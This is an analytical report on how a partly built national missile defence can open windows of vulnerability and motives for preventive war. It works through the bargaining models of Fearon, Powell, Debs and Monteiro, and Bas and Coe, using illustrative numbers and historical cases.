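# Windows of vulnerability and preventive war during a defensive transition

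## What a window is, and why an unfinished defence opens two of them

Nuclear deterrence between large powers rests on retaliation. Each side keeps enough weapons to devastate the other even after a surprise attack, so neither can expect to gain by attacking. A state with a missile defence that stopped most of the retaliation would no longer be deterred in this way. But such a defence takes years to build, and other governments can watch the work. A defensive transition is the period in which a state moves from having no effective missile defence to having one that could blunt a rival's retaliation. In this report, the builder is the state that builds the defence, and the rival is the state whose ability to retaliate is threatened by it.

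The danger is that the builder or its rival decides to fight before the transition is over. The rival may reason that its missiles would get through today but might not in five years. The builder may reason that it has an advantage now, while the rival is repairing its forces. Van Evera, in *Causes of War*, traces this "better now than later" reasoning from Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Spartan fear of Athenian growth, to the American attack on Iraq in 1991.

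### Prevention and preemption

The political scientist Levy, in *Preventive War*, treats preventive war as a strategy in which a state uses force to avoid an expected loss of relative power, although the other side is not about to attack. A state that preempts, by contrast, believes an attack is coming very soon and wants to strike first. It would rather have no war at all, while a state that acts preventively wants a war now because it expects a worse one later.

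Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a fair example of prevention. Russia was finishing the Trans-Siberian Railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur. Even without expecting an imminent Russian attack, Japan had a reason to strike first, because Russia would be a much harder opponent once trains could carry its armies east. Like a missile shield, the railway was a large, visible construction project, and its completion would abruptly shift a balance of power that had been changing slowly.

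Van Evera's example of preemption, in his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. In his book, he describes the same war as partly preventive, because Arab armies were gathering on the borders and Israeli officers reckoned that each day of waiting would add another two hundred casualties. Motives often mix like this, which is why Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive for war. He can think of no war for which that motive was sufficient.

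The strategist Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, adds precautionary war, which a state starts because a threat might one day emerge, without strongly believing that one is developing. A rival that attacked merely because a missile shield had been announced would be close to waging precautionary war, since preventive war requires a more definite threat.

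### Why a leaky defence can still matter

A state's second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons it could still deliver after an enemy had struck first. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted a figure for how many were enough. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, he and his staff settled on a force that could survive a surprise Soviet attack and then destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 percent of the population. The assumptions were arbitrary, as the magazine notes, but they gave planners a measurable standard.

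A disarming capability is the ability to destroy or intercept enough of a rival's nuclear force that the attacker would find the rival's retaliation tolerable. How many cities a government would accept losing is a political question rather than an engineering one, and many governments may not accept losing any.

Some invented numbers show how a defence enters into this. Say the rival has 1,000 warheads and the builder's defence can stop 80. If the rival attacks first with everything, 920 arrive and the defence has made almost no difference. Now let the builder strike first and destroy 900 warheads before launch. The rival fires back the remaining 100, the defence stops 80, and 20 arrive. A defence that was close to useless against the full attack has removed four fifths of the retaliation. (The result is fragile. If the builder's strike destroys only 700 warheads, 220 get through.)

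The rival's damaged nuclear force would also mount only a ragged retaliation, meaning a reduced and poorly coordinated counterstrike. With commanders dead and communications down, missiles might launch in small groups over many hours, with few decoys. A defence with a limited stock of interceptors copes much better with small groups than with a single large wave.

Russia and China make this complaint about Golden Dome, the homeland missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Their joint statement of May 2025, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a first strike with precision conventional weapons, alone or together with nuclear ones, after which American defences would deal with a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". Their 2019 complaint was brief and general, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense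 Critique* notes. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, expects them to object to any strong American homeland defence, with or without interceptors in space. The calculation behind their complaint can still be sound even if they have reasons to exaggerate the threat, as both governments do.

The same arithmetic underlies first-strike stability, a condition in which neither side, even in a crisis, expects to fare much better by striking first than by being struck first. It also shaped US policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), the Johnson and Nixon administrations concluded that a defence against a large Soviet attack was infeasible, and that it would be better to negotiate limits that reduced Soviet incentives to strike first or build more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty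 followed in 1972, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2.

### Opportunity and vulnerability

Van Evera uses "window" for a period when a state's relative strength is falling or about to fall. A window of opportunity is a limited period in which a state can gain by force what it could not gain later, and a window of vulnerability is one in which it is, or believes it is, unusually exposed to attack or coercion. A state can face both at once if it expects to drop from dominance to helplessness.

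Windows also differ in length. In 1914 German leaders saw a window of about three years, because Russia's military build-up would be complete in 1917. Once war was at hand, they had another of only a few weeks, because Germany mobilised faster than Russia. A defensive transition would probably also have both long and short windows. The defence would take years to build, and arguments for preventive war would arise mainly over that long period. The temptation to preempt would come during occasional crises in those years, when hours count.

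Usually only the declining state has a reason to fight early, while the rising state has an equally good reason to keep the peace until it has finished rising. In a defensive transition, however, each side can see itself as the one in decline. The rival declines as the defence grows. The builder, once it has an advantage, declines if the rival hides its missiles better, builds more of them or learns to fool the interceptors. Van Evera allows for this, noting that where a trend may later reverse, the state now in decline can also fear a preventive attack by the state now rising.

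Windows also do damage short of deliberate attack. Leaders who expect to weaken take bigger risks in diplomacy and rush negotiations. They also stop trusting promises, with good reason. A side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to use that strength, so a bargain both sides would prefer to war may fail. Theorists call this the commitment problem. Even if the builder sincerely promises never to attack from behind its shield, the rival has no obvious way to enforce that promise ten years later.

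Van Evera himself raises a serious objection to this argument. In his lecture notes, he says that windows are often perceived but rarely real. In the book, he argues that secure second-strike forces make windows largely disappear, because a state that can still destroy its enemy after absorbing an attack has little to fear from a shift in the balance of forces. Such a state can also restore its security more easily by building weapons than by going to war, since a secure deterrent is much easier to build than to put at risk. In a defensive transition, the objection holds as long as the rival's ability to retaliate stays secure, but a working defence would remove that security. The objection therefore depends on whether the rival can add missiles and countermeasures faster than the builder can add defences.

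### The transition in three stages

Real programmes won't have clean borders, but it helps to cut the transition into three.

At the start there is no useful defence, so an attack by either side would ruin both. The builder loses nothing by waiting, because its defence gets closer with time. Waiting is more dangerous for the rival, but the danger is distant and uncertain, and the rival has years to add missiles and decoys. The project may also fail. CSIS finds it hard to imagine Beijing or Moscow answering the decision to build with a massive nuclear strike, and thinks they would more likely develop weapons to counter the defence. That seems right. But limited interference with the defence would also be easiest and least risky at this stage, when the threat is most speculative, because there is little to hit and the rival's own deterrent is intact.

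In the invented example, a rival facing a partial defence can land 920 warheads if it strikes first and perhaps 20 if it strikes second, and the smaller figure may shrink with each year it waits. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), another think tank, American policy has long avoided seeking full protection against Russia and China for fear that defences might provoke an arms race or make those states feel pressed to strike first in a crisis. But the builder still has its own second-strike force, so a first strike would ensure that the builder suffers too without saving the rival. To choose it in peacetime, the rival's leaders would have to think that a later attack or subjugation was nearly certain, and worse than ruin now. The threshold is much lower in a crisis, when an attack appears to be on its way.

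The builder gains by waiting if its defence improves faster than the rival's forces recover, and it should then want to avoid conflict. If new submarines or mobile missiles will restore the rival's ability to retaliate before the defence is ready, the builder's best time to attack may be now, with a defence that nobody has tested against a real attack.

When the defence is nearly complete, the rival's window has mostly shut. Its missiles would achieve little even in a first strike, so it gains by waiting only if it can rebuild, preferably in secret. The builder's window of opportunity is at its widest, and it could disarm the rival or threaten to do so to win concessions. But the builder is also safer than ever, which weakens the case for such drastic action. Its remaining reason to act is the fear that its advantage won't last, because its window closes if the rival finds a way through the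 shield.

Both windows can therefore be open at the same time, especially in the middle stage. The rival's window closes as the defence grows, while the builder's closes if the rival's forces recover. Each government can see the other's timetable, which gives it a further reason to expect an attack.

The middle stage may last a very long time. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that a space-based defence would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, and they judge that highly effective countermeasures are within easy reach of Russia and China. According to an article in War on the Rocks, even a partly built system would change nuclear strategy across the world overnight. The two claims are compatible because a shield might never work well and still frighten people. Van Evera considers every alternative to mutual vulnerability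 more dangerous than mutual vulnerability, and he thinks the worst case is leaders wrongly believing they have escaped it.

Some windows also create a stronger motive for preventive war than others. Levy argues that this motive grows with the size, permanence and probably the speed of the expected shift in power, and is strongest when the shift crosses a threshold. It weakens when the declining state has other ways to protect itself. A shield built over twenty years against a rival that can afford new missiles should be less worrying than one built in three.

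### What "preventive war" covers

The phrase suggests an all-out nuclear strike. In a defensive transition the possible actions start well below that:

- Sabotage of the defence programme, by cyberattack or other covert means. Levy does not count covert action as preventive war, since he reserves the term for open military force, but the aim is the same.
- An open attack on the defence itself: its satellites, radars or interceptor sites.
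- A raid on the other side's weapons plants or test sites. Israel did this to an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. Silverstone (2016), in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*, recalls that the US defence secretary William Perry urged air strikes on North Korea's Yongbyon complex in 1994.
- Provocation. German leaders in 1914 wanted war but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.
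- A conventional strike by the builder on the rival's nuclear forces, with the defence in reserve for whatever survives.
- A full nuclear first strike by either side.

An argument that supports one kind of preventive attack may fail for another. The value of sabotage or a raid depends on how much time it gains. Levy notes that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too brief to justify the risk. Gray thinks preventive action is occasionally necessary, but wants it to be a raid and not an invasion. An attack on satellites raises the question of whether the builder would start a nuclear war over hardware, and limited strikes can escalate. The case for a full strike depends almost entirely on how much retaliation would get through.

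Silverstone's paradox is that a state can win a preventive war and end up less secure. He bases it on Bismarck's reasoning about France. In 1875 the German army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, estimated that fighting a recovered France in 1877 would kill 100,000 more Germans than fighting at once. Bismarck shared the worry about France but refused to attack, because he expected the rest of Europe to combine against a Germany that had started such a war. Silverstone makes an exception for the complete annihilation of the enemy, and a disarming nuclear strike comes closer to that than anything Bismarck could have done. His warning therefore applies only in part to such a strike, and the part that still applies is mostly the danger of how other nuclear powers would react.

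Five kinds of evidence bear on whether anyone would act on such a window. Formal models can show whether the reasoning is coherent and what it has to assume. Force calculations test whether the advantage of striking first over striking second really increases as a defence grows. Archives record what leaders said and did when they thought time was against them, and statistics and experiments give some idea of how often people in that position choose to fight. Current expert assessments cover the systems governments are planning now. No past case matches a defensive transition exactly. The United States around 1950 and the Soviet Union in 1969 each expected power to shift against them, but because of growing Soviet and Chinese arsenals respectively, not a nationwide missile shield. The Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s was meant to produce such a shield but did not.

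## When a shift in power makes war rational: the bargaining models

The "better now than later" argument for war is incomplete because it leaves out what the other side might offer. A state that is growing stronger does not want a war while it is still weak, so it should be willing to make concessions to avoid one. A declining state that can get by negotiation what it could expect to get by fighting has no reason to fight. A half-finished missile defence can therefore make war rational only if something stops the two governments from making a deal.

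### Why war is a puzzle

War harms both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it would end in. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates this with two players dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each player, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better. A split is still better for both when the odds are lopsided. A player with a 90 percent chance of winning would value the fight at $70, and the weaker player should be glad to give up $80 to avoid it.

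The argument assumes that the two sides can divide the stake and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake. Fearon considers both assumptions reasonable. States can add money to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, or link the deal to other issues. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that even if nobody can divide the stake, the two sides could in principle draw lots at the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting. The difficulty would be making the loser hand over the stake afterwards.

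That leaves two ways for rational leaders to miss a bargain. One is private information. If both players feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 gives both that much. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how good the Japanese army was, but could not prove it without revealing how it planned to win. The other is the commitment problem, which requires no mistake by anyone. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the two governments fight even though they agree about who is stronger and how that will change, and understand each other's motives perfectly.

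### The condition for war

Suppose two states share a stake worth 1 in every period, such as a year. The declining side would win a war today with probability p, and from next period on with a lower probability p′. The winner takes the whole stake permanently. War reduces the declining side's payoff by c in every period, win or lose. The declining side gives next period's payoffs a weight of δ (delta), so if δ = 0.9, a gain next period counts for nine tenths of the same gain today.

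If each payoff is expressed as an average per period, holding the whole stake forever is worth 1. The present period contributes 1 − δ of that total, and all later periods together contribute δ.

On that scale, fighting today is worth p − c. If the declining side waits, the best offer it can possibly get today is the whole stake, which is worth 1 − δ. From next period on, the rising side has no reason to offer more than it must. The declining side could still fight then, for p′ − c, so the rising side gives it just that much. If p′ − c is negative, the threat to fight is empty and the declining side gets nothing. It therefore fights today when

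p − c > (1 − δ) + δ · max(0, p′ − c)

Fearon writes this as δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning and c_B is the total cost of war, expressed as a single sum. The two inequalities are the same apart from the floor at zero.

War can break out even when the rising side offers everything it can today. The rising side would also promise a bigger share later, but because of the commitment problem, the declining side can't rely on that promise. The declining side can't commit to its own future actions either. If it could bind itself to fight next period rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power wouldn't fall, and it would have no need to fight now.

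According to Fearon, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over the United States, which depended on oil.

Fearon's other example is 1914. Austria and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary from within. Russia could in principle have promised to hold back, but the promise wasn't worth proposing because it was plainly unenforceable. A stronger Russia could press a little harder each year, and Austria would have to give way. Fearon doesn't claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he thinks the fear of decline mainly made them more willing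 to risk war.

### Speed and patience

Suppose δ = 0.9, p = 0.7 and c = 0.2. These figures and all those that follow are illustrations, since nobody has measured p or δ for a real nuclear rivalry. Fighting today is worth 0.5 to the declining side. Waiting is worth 0.1 for today, plus 0.9 times whatever it can get later. War follows if the declining side's chance of winning will drop below about 0.64, a loss of only six percentage points.

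Now let the chance fall much further, to 0.4, but by 0.05 in each period. There is no war. The rising side can keep the peace all the way down if it pays enough:

| Period | Declining side's chance of winning | Smallest share of the stake that prevents war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 85% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 6 | 0.45 | 70% |
| 7 onwards | 0.40 | 20% |

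When the shift is spread over six periods, the rising side can compensate the declining side for each small loss of power out of that period's stake. If the whole shift came at once, the rising side would have only one period's stake to offer. Even all of it would bring the declining side only to 0.28, compared with 0.5 from fighting. The speed of a shift therefore matters more than its total size.

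How fast a decline must be to cause war depends on how patient the states are, and a small change in patience can change the result. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 makes the same gradual decline lead to war at the first step, because the present counts for less and a concession today does less to offset the declining state's future losses. Krainin (2015) shows more generally that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist, and that the war may come only after a delay. Delay makes sense when an abrupt drop is some way off. A state that expects to be as strong next year as it is now, but much weaker the year after, can wait another year. Its incentive to attack is greatest in the last period before the drop.

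### Who keeps the savings from peace

The condition above assumes that after the shift the rising side keeps everything the two save by not fighting. Powell uses a more demanding test, which is whether the declining side would fight even if it could have all of those savings for itself. He starts from what each side can "lock in" by force, meaning the value it can secure by fighting now whatever the other does. The bargaining surplus is the part of the total that neither side could secure this way. War is then unavoidable if the rising side's lock-in value grows by more, in a single period, than the whole surplus:

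δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here B is the total value of the stake over time, M₁ is what the rising side can lock in, and M₂ is what the declining side can lock in.

This takes a much bigger shift. If the earlier numbers hold and the rising side also loses 0.2 by fighting, the declining side's chance of winning must fall from 0.7 to below about 0.24, rather than below 0.64, before war is certain. Between those two figures, peace depends on how the two sides will divide the savings once the rising side is stronger. A rising side that could commit itself only to moderately generous terms would often still avoid the war.

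Powell also treats an advantage in striking first as a kind of power shift. A state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which immediately weakens its own position. Fearon had already shown that no division of the stake is safe from attack once striking first raises one side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If each side's costs are 0.2, the increase must exceed 0.4.

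But he doubts that leaders reason like this. Even in July 1914, when European governments apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first, the worry arose late in the crisis, and governments weighed it against the political disadvantages of starting a war. He expects first-strike advantages to make war more likely by narrowing the range of acceptable bargains, which makes other disputes harder to settle. A partial missile defence would probably have this effect, because it works best against retaliation by a force that a first strike has already weakened.

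### What nuclear costs do to the argument

These examples have assumed a fairly low cost of war. In Fearon's version, raising the cost barely makes preventive war less attractive at first, because a costlier war also weakens the declining side's threat to fight later. With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.7, the declining side fights if its chance of winning will fall below 0.67 when c = 0, below 0.64 when c = 0.2, and below 0.61 when c = 0.5. Once c reaches 0.6, no fall in power is large enough to cause war.

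With c = 0.8, for example, fighting is worth −0.1, while taking the whole stake for one period and then surrendering it for ever is worth 0.1. The declining state therefore does not start a preventive war, however steep its decline.

In Powell's version, costs matter from the start because the declining side can receive what is saved by avoiding war. For very patient states, he finds that the declining side's chance of winning must fall by more than d/(1 − d) for war to be rational, where d is the fraction of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, the fall must exceed a quarter. If war destroys half, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat isn't enough. A large nuclear war would destroy much more than half of nearly anything two governments might fight over.

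So if the worst that can happen to a disarmed state is to lose the dispute, the costs of nuclear war rule out a deliberate preventive war. That conclusion depends entirely on the floor of zero in the condition, which may be wrong. The leaders of a state that can no longer retaliate may expect to lose much more than the stake. They may expect endless demands, the overthrow of their government, the break-up of their country, or a nuclear attack.

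Call that expected loss L, in the same units as the stake, and put −L in place of the floor. With c = 0.8, waiting is now worth 0.1 − 0.9L, while fighting is still worth −0.1. War returns when L exceeds about 0.22. (This supposes that the declining side would do no better by fighting later, which is true enough of a state that has really lost its deterrent.)

A state that fought and lost would presumably suffer the same fate, which raises the threshold for L to about 0.33. The threshold also rises with the damage war does. If that damage is worth three times the stake (c = 3), L must exceed about 2.7, or 4 if defeat brings the same fate.

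Leaders wouldn't know that fate in advance. They would have to guess the chance that the shield will work and that the builder will use it to do its worst. Suppose c = 3 and the feared outcome is worth −3, which makes subjugation about as bad as the war itself. Leaving aside what happens after a defeat, the chance must be about 89 percent before fighting makes sense. If the feared outcome is worth −10, 27 percent is enough. With c this large, small changes in the odds of winning hardly matter, and the decision depends mainly on how bad leaders think the feared outcome would be and how likely they think it is.

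This gives the builder a strong reason to look harmless, but it has to overcome the same commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might persuade adversaries that it would not "trample" them if advanced AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The paper concludes that this would be hard if adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain the advantage and intended to trample them. It would be much easier if they remained unsure, because reassurance would only have to keep their fear below the point at which they would fight. A government with a missile shield would face a similar task.

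States also sometimes have options other than war and submission. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would wage preventive war over AI, but adds that a state might still run the risk of a nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The paper's precedent is American behaviour in the Cuban missile crisis.

A state can rationally risk a nuclear war that it would not deliberately start. Suppose the rival could halt the shield by sabotage or a limited attack and so keep half of the stake, at some risk of a nuclear war with c = 3. Submission is again worth 0.1, with no extra penalty. Acting is then better than submitting as long as the risk of escalation stays below about 14 percent. So smaller preventive actions can be rational even when the destruction of a nuclear war rules out a full strike, and leaders who underestimate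 the risk of escalation would find them attractive.

### The model in a defensive transition

The rival is the obvious declining side, but its decline is unusual. A missile defence lowers the builder's cost of war by removing retaliation, without improving its armies. Powell's version covers this case because what a state can secure by force depends on its costs as well as its odds of winning. If the builder's odds stay even but its cost of war falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the value it can secure by force rises from zero to 0.4.

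The builder becomes the declining side when the rival is about to recover. Suppose that this year the builder could fight with a 0.9 chance of winning at a cost of 0.2, and that next year the rival's new submarines will raise the cost to 0.8. Fighting now is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.19, so the builder attacks. It would attack at any present cost below about 0.71, but the cost is hard to keep that low when a single warhead that gets through the defense can destroy a city.

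The two sides also fear different things from waiting. The worst the builder should expect is a return to mutual vulnerability, an unpleasant but familiar condition. The rival may become dependent on the builder to a degree that no large nuclear power has ever experienced. The builder's main reason for war is therefore that fighting now would do it little harm, while the rival's is fear of what peace would become. A promise of restraint helps calm the rival, but the surest way to hold back the builder is for the rival to keep some retaliation that the builder cannot stop.

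If both governments expect the same course of events, the two windows should not overlap, because one side's loss of power is the other's gain and the side about to gain prefers to wait. Both will want war in the same year only if they disagree, with the rival expecting the shield to work and the builder expecting the countermeasures to work. Such disagreement is quite possible over a weapon that nobody can test realistically, and it adds a problem of private information to the commitment problem.

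Planners should worry about a shift in bargaining power within a year or two, which steady construction can produce. In the invented case used earlier, 100 of the rival's warheads survive a first strike. Raising interceptions from zero to 40 leaves 60 warheads, which would still ruin the builder, so little changes politically. Another increase of 40, from 60 to 100, removes the threat altogether. The most dangerous period would come shortly before the remaining retaliation fell to a level the builder might accept, though it may not be possible to tell when that is.

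A slower build-up helps only if the builder has something to concede in the meantime. In the table above, the declining side keeps 95 percent of the stake in the first period. It is hard to imagine a government that spends heavily on a shield and also concedes nearly everything in dispute to the country whose missiles the shield is meant to stop. The builder could instead limit its own new strength. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by doing so, and he reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, which reduced their incentive to attack it. A cap on interceptors would serve the same purpose. The build-up is also a choice, and Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that preventive war over a chosen build-up requires uncertainty about the choice.

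Powell adds that war can be rational even without a sudden shift in power. A state may prefer to try once to remove a threat by force rather than pay to deter it indefinitely. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. An open-ended race between interceptors and countermeasures would put both sides under this kind of strain. The argument works only if war costs less than the arms spending it would avoid, and a war that destroyed several cities would cost more than almost any defence budget.

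### How much the assumptions matter

Both models treat a state as a single actor, although governments contain factions and leaders have careers. Fearon replies that we need to know why a unified, rational state would fight before we can tell what domestic politics adds. Powell shows how domestic politics can add a reason for war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the ruling faction has an even chance of keeping power in peacetime, and victory would raise that chance to 90 percent. If victory is likely enough and power brings a large enough share of the spoils, the faction takes the country to war even though the country as a whole would do better to settle. It does so, for example, if the chance of victory is 70 percent and whichever faction is out of power gets a fifth of the spoils. If war destroyed half the stake instead, the faction would keep the peace.

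Domestic politics can also work against war. Elected leaders suffer the political damage from a war fought now, as Levy notes, and can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. This has the same effect as a lower δ. At δ = 0.8, the chance of winning in the first example must fall below 0.575, rather than 0.64, before war is rational. But Levy also cites evidence that people take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and that they discount future losses less than future gains. Both tendencies would make leaders who see themselves in decline more willing to fight than the model predicts.

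A two-state model also leaves out third parties. A great power that weakens itself in a preventive war becomes more vulnerable to them, which Levy counts as a reason for caution when there are several great powers. If Russia fought the United States over a missile shield, for example, it would emerge weaker beside an undamaged China. Raising c can account for this, but it is less clear how to model two rivals threatened by the same shield, each of which might hope that the other will deal with it.

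A further assumption is that everybody knows how large the shift will be. Doubt about this does not always favour peace. Suppose that in the first example, where war does little damage, the shield will either fail, leaving the rival's chance of winning at 0.7, or work well enough to leave the rival with nothing. The rival then fights if it puts the chance that the shield will work above 11 percent. Doubt does favour peace if the rival will learn whether the shield works while it can still act, because it can then wait for the tests. It also does so when war is very destructive, as in the nuclear examples, where leaders needed to be fairly sure that waiting would end terribly before they would attack. Early in a transition, both conditions favour waiting.

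Levy also complains that formal models lump all kinds of power together. Germany in 1914 worried about Russia's army, whereas Japan in 1941 worried about its shortage of resources. The usual defence is that p stands for the combined effect of everything that influences the outcome of a war. That is logically fair, but it is still hard to work out how much a given number of interceptors would change the outcome.

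Finally, the model assumes that war settles the matter permanently, but the effects of real victories fade. In the earlier example of a sudden fall from 0.7 to 0.4 with c = 0.2, a permanent victory made fighting worthwhile. If the loser instead recovers after some years, leaving the declining side with the same poor bargain it would have had without a war, the result of the war must last about eight periods for fighting to be worthwhile. A nuclear first strike that left the builder able to retaliate would settle nothing in the rival's favour, and a limited attack on the shield might delay it by only two or three years. On these numbers, that delay is far too short to justify a war, though it could justify an action involving much smaller losses.

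## Models in which the build-up is hidden or can be bargained over

In the models so far, power shifts by itself, as it might when one economy outgrows another. But a government chooses to build a missile defence, knows that its rival may object, and could stop building it. Several theorists model the build-up as a choice of this kind. Most of them have nuclear programmes in mind, where an arming state may build a bomb and an observing state may attack to prevent it.

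### Building in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, not economic growth. In their model, the arming state first decides whether to invest. The observing state then receives a signal, which may miss a real programme but never gives a false alarm. The observing state either attacks or offers a settlement, and the arming state accepts the offer or fights. An investment that has not been stopped shifts power in the next round.

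The threat of attack is credible if the observing state would lose more from the shift than from a preventive war. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the whole dispute is worth 100. A finished bomb would move 50 of that to the arming state, which spends 10 on the programme, and each side would lose 20 in a preventive war. If the observing state can see any programme, it will attack, because 20 is less than 50. The arming state knows this and never starts, so there is no war. If each side would instead lose 60 in a war, the threat is not credible. The arming state then builds the bomb and the observing state accepts it, again without war.

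Now suppose the observing state sees nothing and has to guess. It attacks if

bS > C

where b is the probability that the other side is building, S is the loss from a finished programme and C is the cost of war. Here b must exceed 40 percent. No predictable plan works for either side. An arming state that never expected an attack would build, and one that was certain of an attack wouldn't waste the 10. Game Theory 101's *Covert Nuclear Programs* compares this to a penalty kick, where a kicker who always aims at the same corner is easy to stop. Both sides end up acting unpredictably, and some attacks hit states that are building nothing.

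Better intelligence helps, though not evenly:

| Chance of detecting a programme | How often the arming state builds | How often war occurs | How often war hits a state that isn't building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| 50% | 57% | 52% | 14% |
| Above 57% | Never | Never | Never |

In the middle row, where the observing state would detect half of all programmes, the arming state builds more often than it would without monitoring. When the observing state finds nothing, it is less worried that a programme exists, so it attacks less often and a hidden programme is more likely to escape attack.

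Mistaken attacks are more likely when the cost of war is lower. If a build-up can't be detected and war costs 10, a 20 percent suspicion that a state is building justifies attacking it, and four in five such attacks hit states that aren't building. Debs and Monteiro conclude more generally that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

This is how they explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Washington expected the war to cost little compared with the harm an Iraqi bomb might do, and it couldn't rule out a programme, so it attacked without conclusive evidence. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a lack of evidence reassured nobody. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a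 family quarrel. When American analysts concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption. The explanation seems right about the uncertainty but fits the cost less well, since the model assumes that governments know C and the war turned out to be very expensive.

A rival can count interceptors in orbit, so a shield isn't hidden the way a secret weapons programme is, but the rival can't see how many warheads the interceptors would stop. It may therefore attack a shield that doesn't work, much as a state that suspects a secret bomb programme may attack a country that doesn't have one.

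The analogy also fails for a more basic reason, which is that the builder already has nuclear weapons. As in the earlier models, nuclear war would be so destructive that a full attack is ruled out unless the rival expects to lose far more than the dispute, so the builder can usually work openly. A limited attack on the satellites may still be worthwhile. Suppose nuclear war means a loss of 300 on the scale used here, and a limited attack would save half of the 50 at a 5 percent risk of such a war. The expected loss from that risk is 15, while the attack saves 25 only if the shield would otherwise work. The rival should therefore attack if it puts the chance that the shield would work above 60 percent.

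Debs and Monteiro's model fits a defensive transition better with the roles reversed. The rival can develop decoys or hide mobile missiles in secret, and the builder has to guess whether its advantage is about to disappear. A good shield makes war less damaging to the builder, so their reasoning suggests that the builder also becomes more likely to attack a rival that is doing nothing to recover.

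### Waiting until the last moment

A nuclear programme takes years, so the observing state can put off deciding whether to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models an observing state that has imperfect information about the effort and progress of a programme. Without a deal, the state watches and attacks only when the programme seems close to completion.

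With the same numbers, suppose an attack would work equally well at any time before completion, and that next year's losses count for nine tenths of this year's. If h is the chance that the arming state finishes its bomb within the year, fighting now costs 20, and waiting a year before fighting costs

0.9 × [50h + 20(1 − h)]

Waiting is better as long as h is below about 7 percent. The observing state can therefore tolerate a young programme for a long time and then suddenly become dangerous when a new estimate raises h above that level.

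Chance then matters a great deal, because the programme may advance before the observing state finds out. In Bas and Coe's model, a state can acquire the bomb by surprise, and suspected progress can lead to crises and to wars that may be mistaken. They report that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain most of the dealings between arming states and potential attackers. They also warn that delaying programmes or monitoring them better may encourage proliferation. The middle row of the table shows one way this can happen.

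In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a programme are most likely when it is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building.

A rival that reasoned this way about a shield would complain about the early launches and save its serious threats for later, while the builder might hold out for better terms. But it is harder to tell when a shield is nearly complete than when a bomb is, because a country can test a new bomb but nobody can test a shield against a real attack. Intelligence estimates would therefore matter more for a shield and be less reliable.

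A rival facing a shield also has less reason to wait until the last moment, because interference is easiest early on, when there is little to hit. In the example, an attack just before completion works as well as an early one.

Bas and Coe prove that no war occurs in their model once the arming state has nuclear weapons. The proof depends on the shift in power being over by then, after which settling is better than fighting. A shield starts a new shift in power between states that already have nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't rule out a preventive war against a nuclear-armed state that is building a shield.

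### Hurrying while nobody can attack

An arming state also has to consider when the threat of preventive war will be strongest. The political scientist William Spaniel studies a case in which that threat is not credible today but will be later. The arming state then has a window of opportunity to build, and if it agrees to wait, it will lose both that chance and any reward for not building.

The earlier example shows why a bribe may not work. If the dispute is worth 100 in total and each year counts for nine tenths as much as the year before, the dispute is worth 10 a year. A bomb worth 50 therefore adds 5 a year to the arming state's share. If the other side could never attack, both governments would accept a payment of between 4 and 5 a year, since the arming state would also save the 10 that the programme costs.

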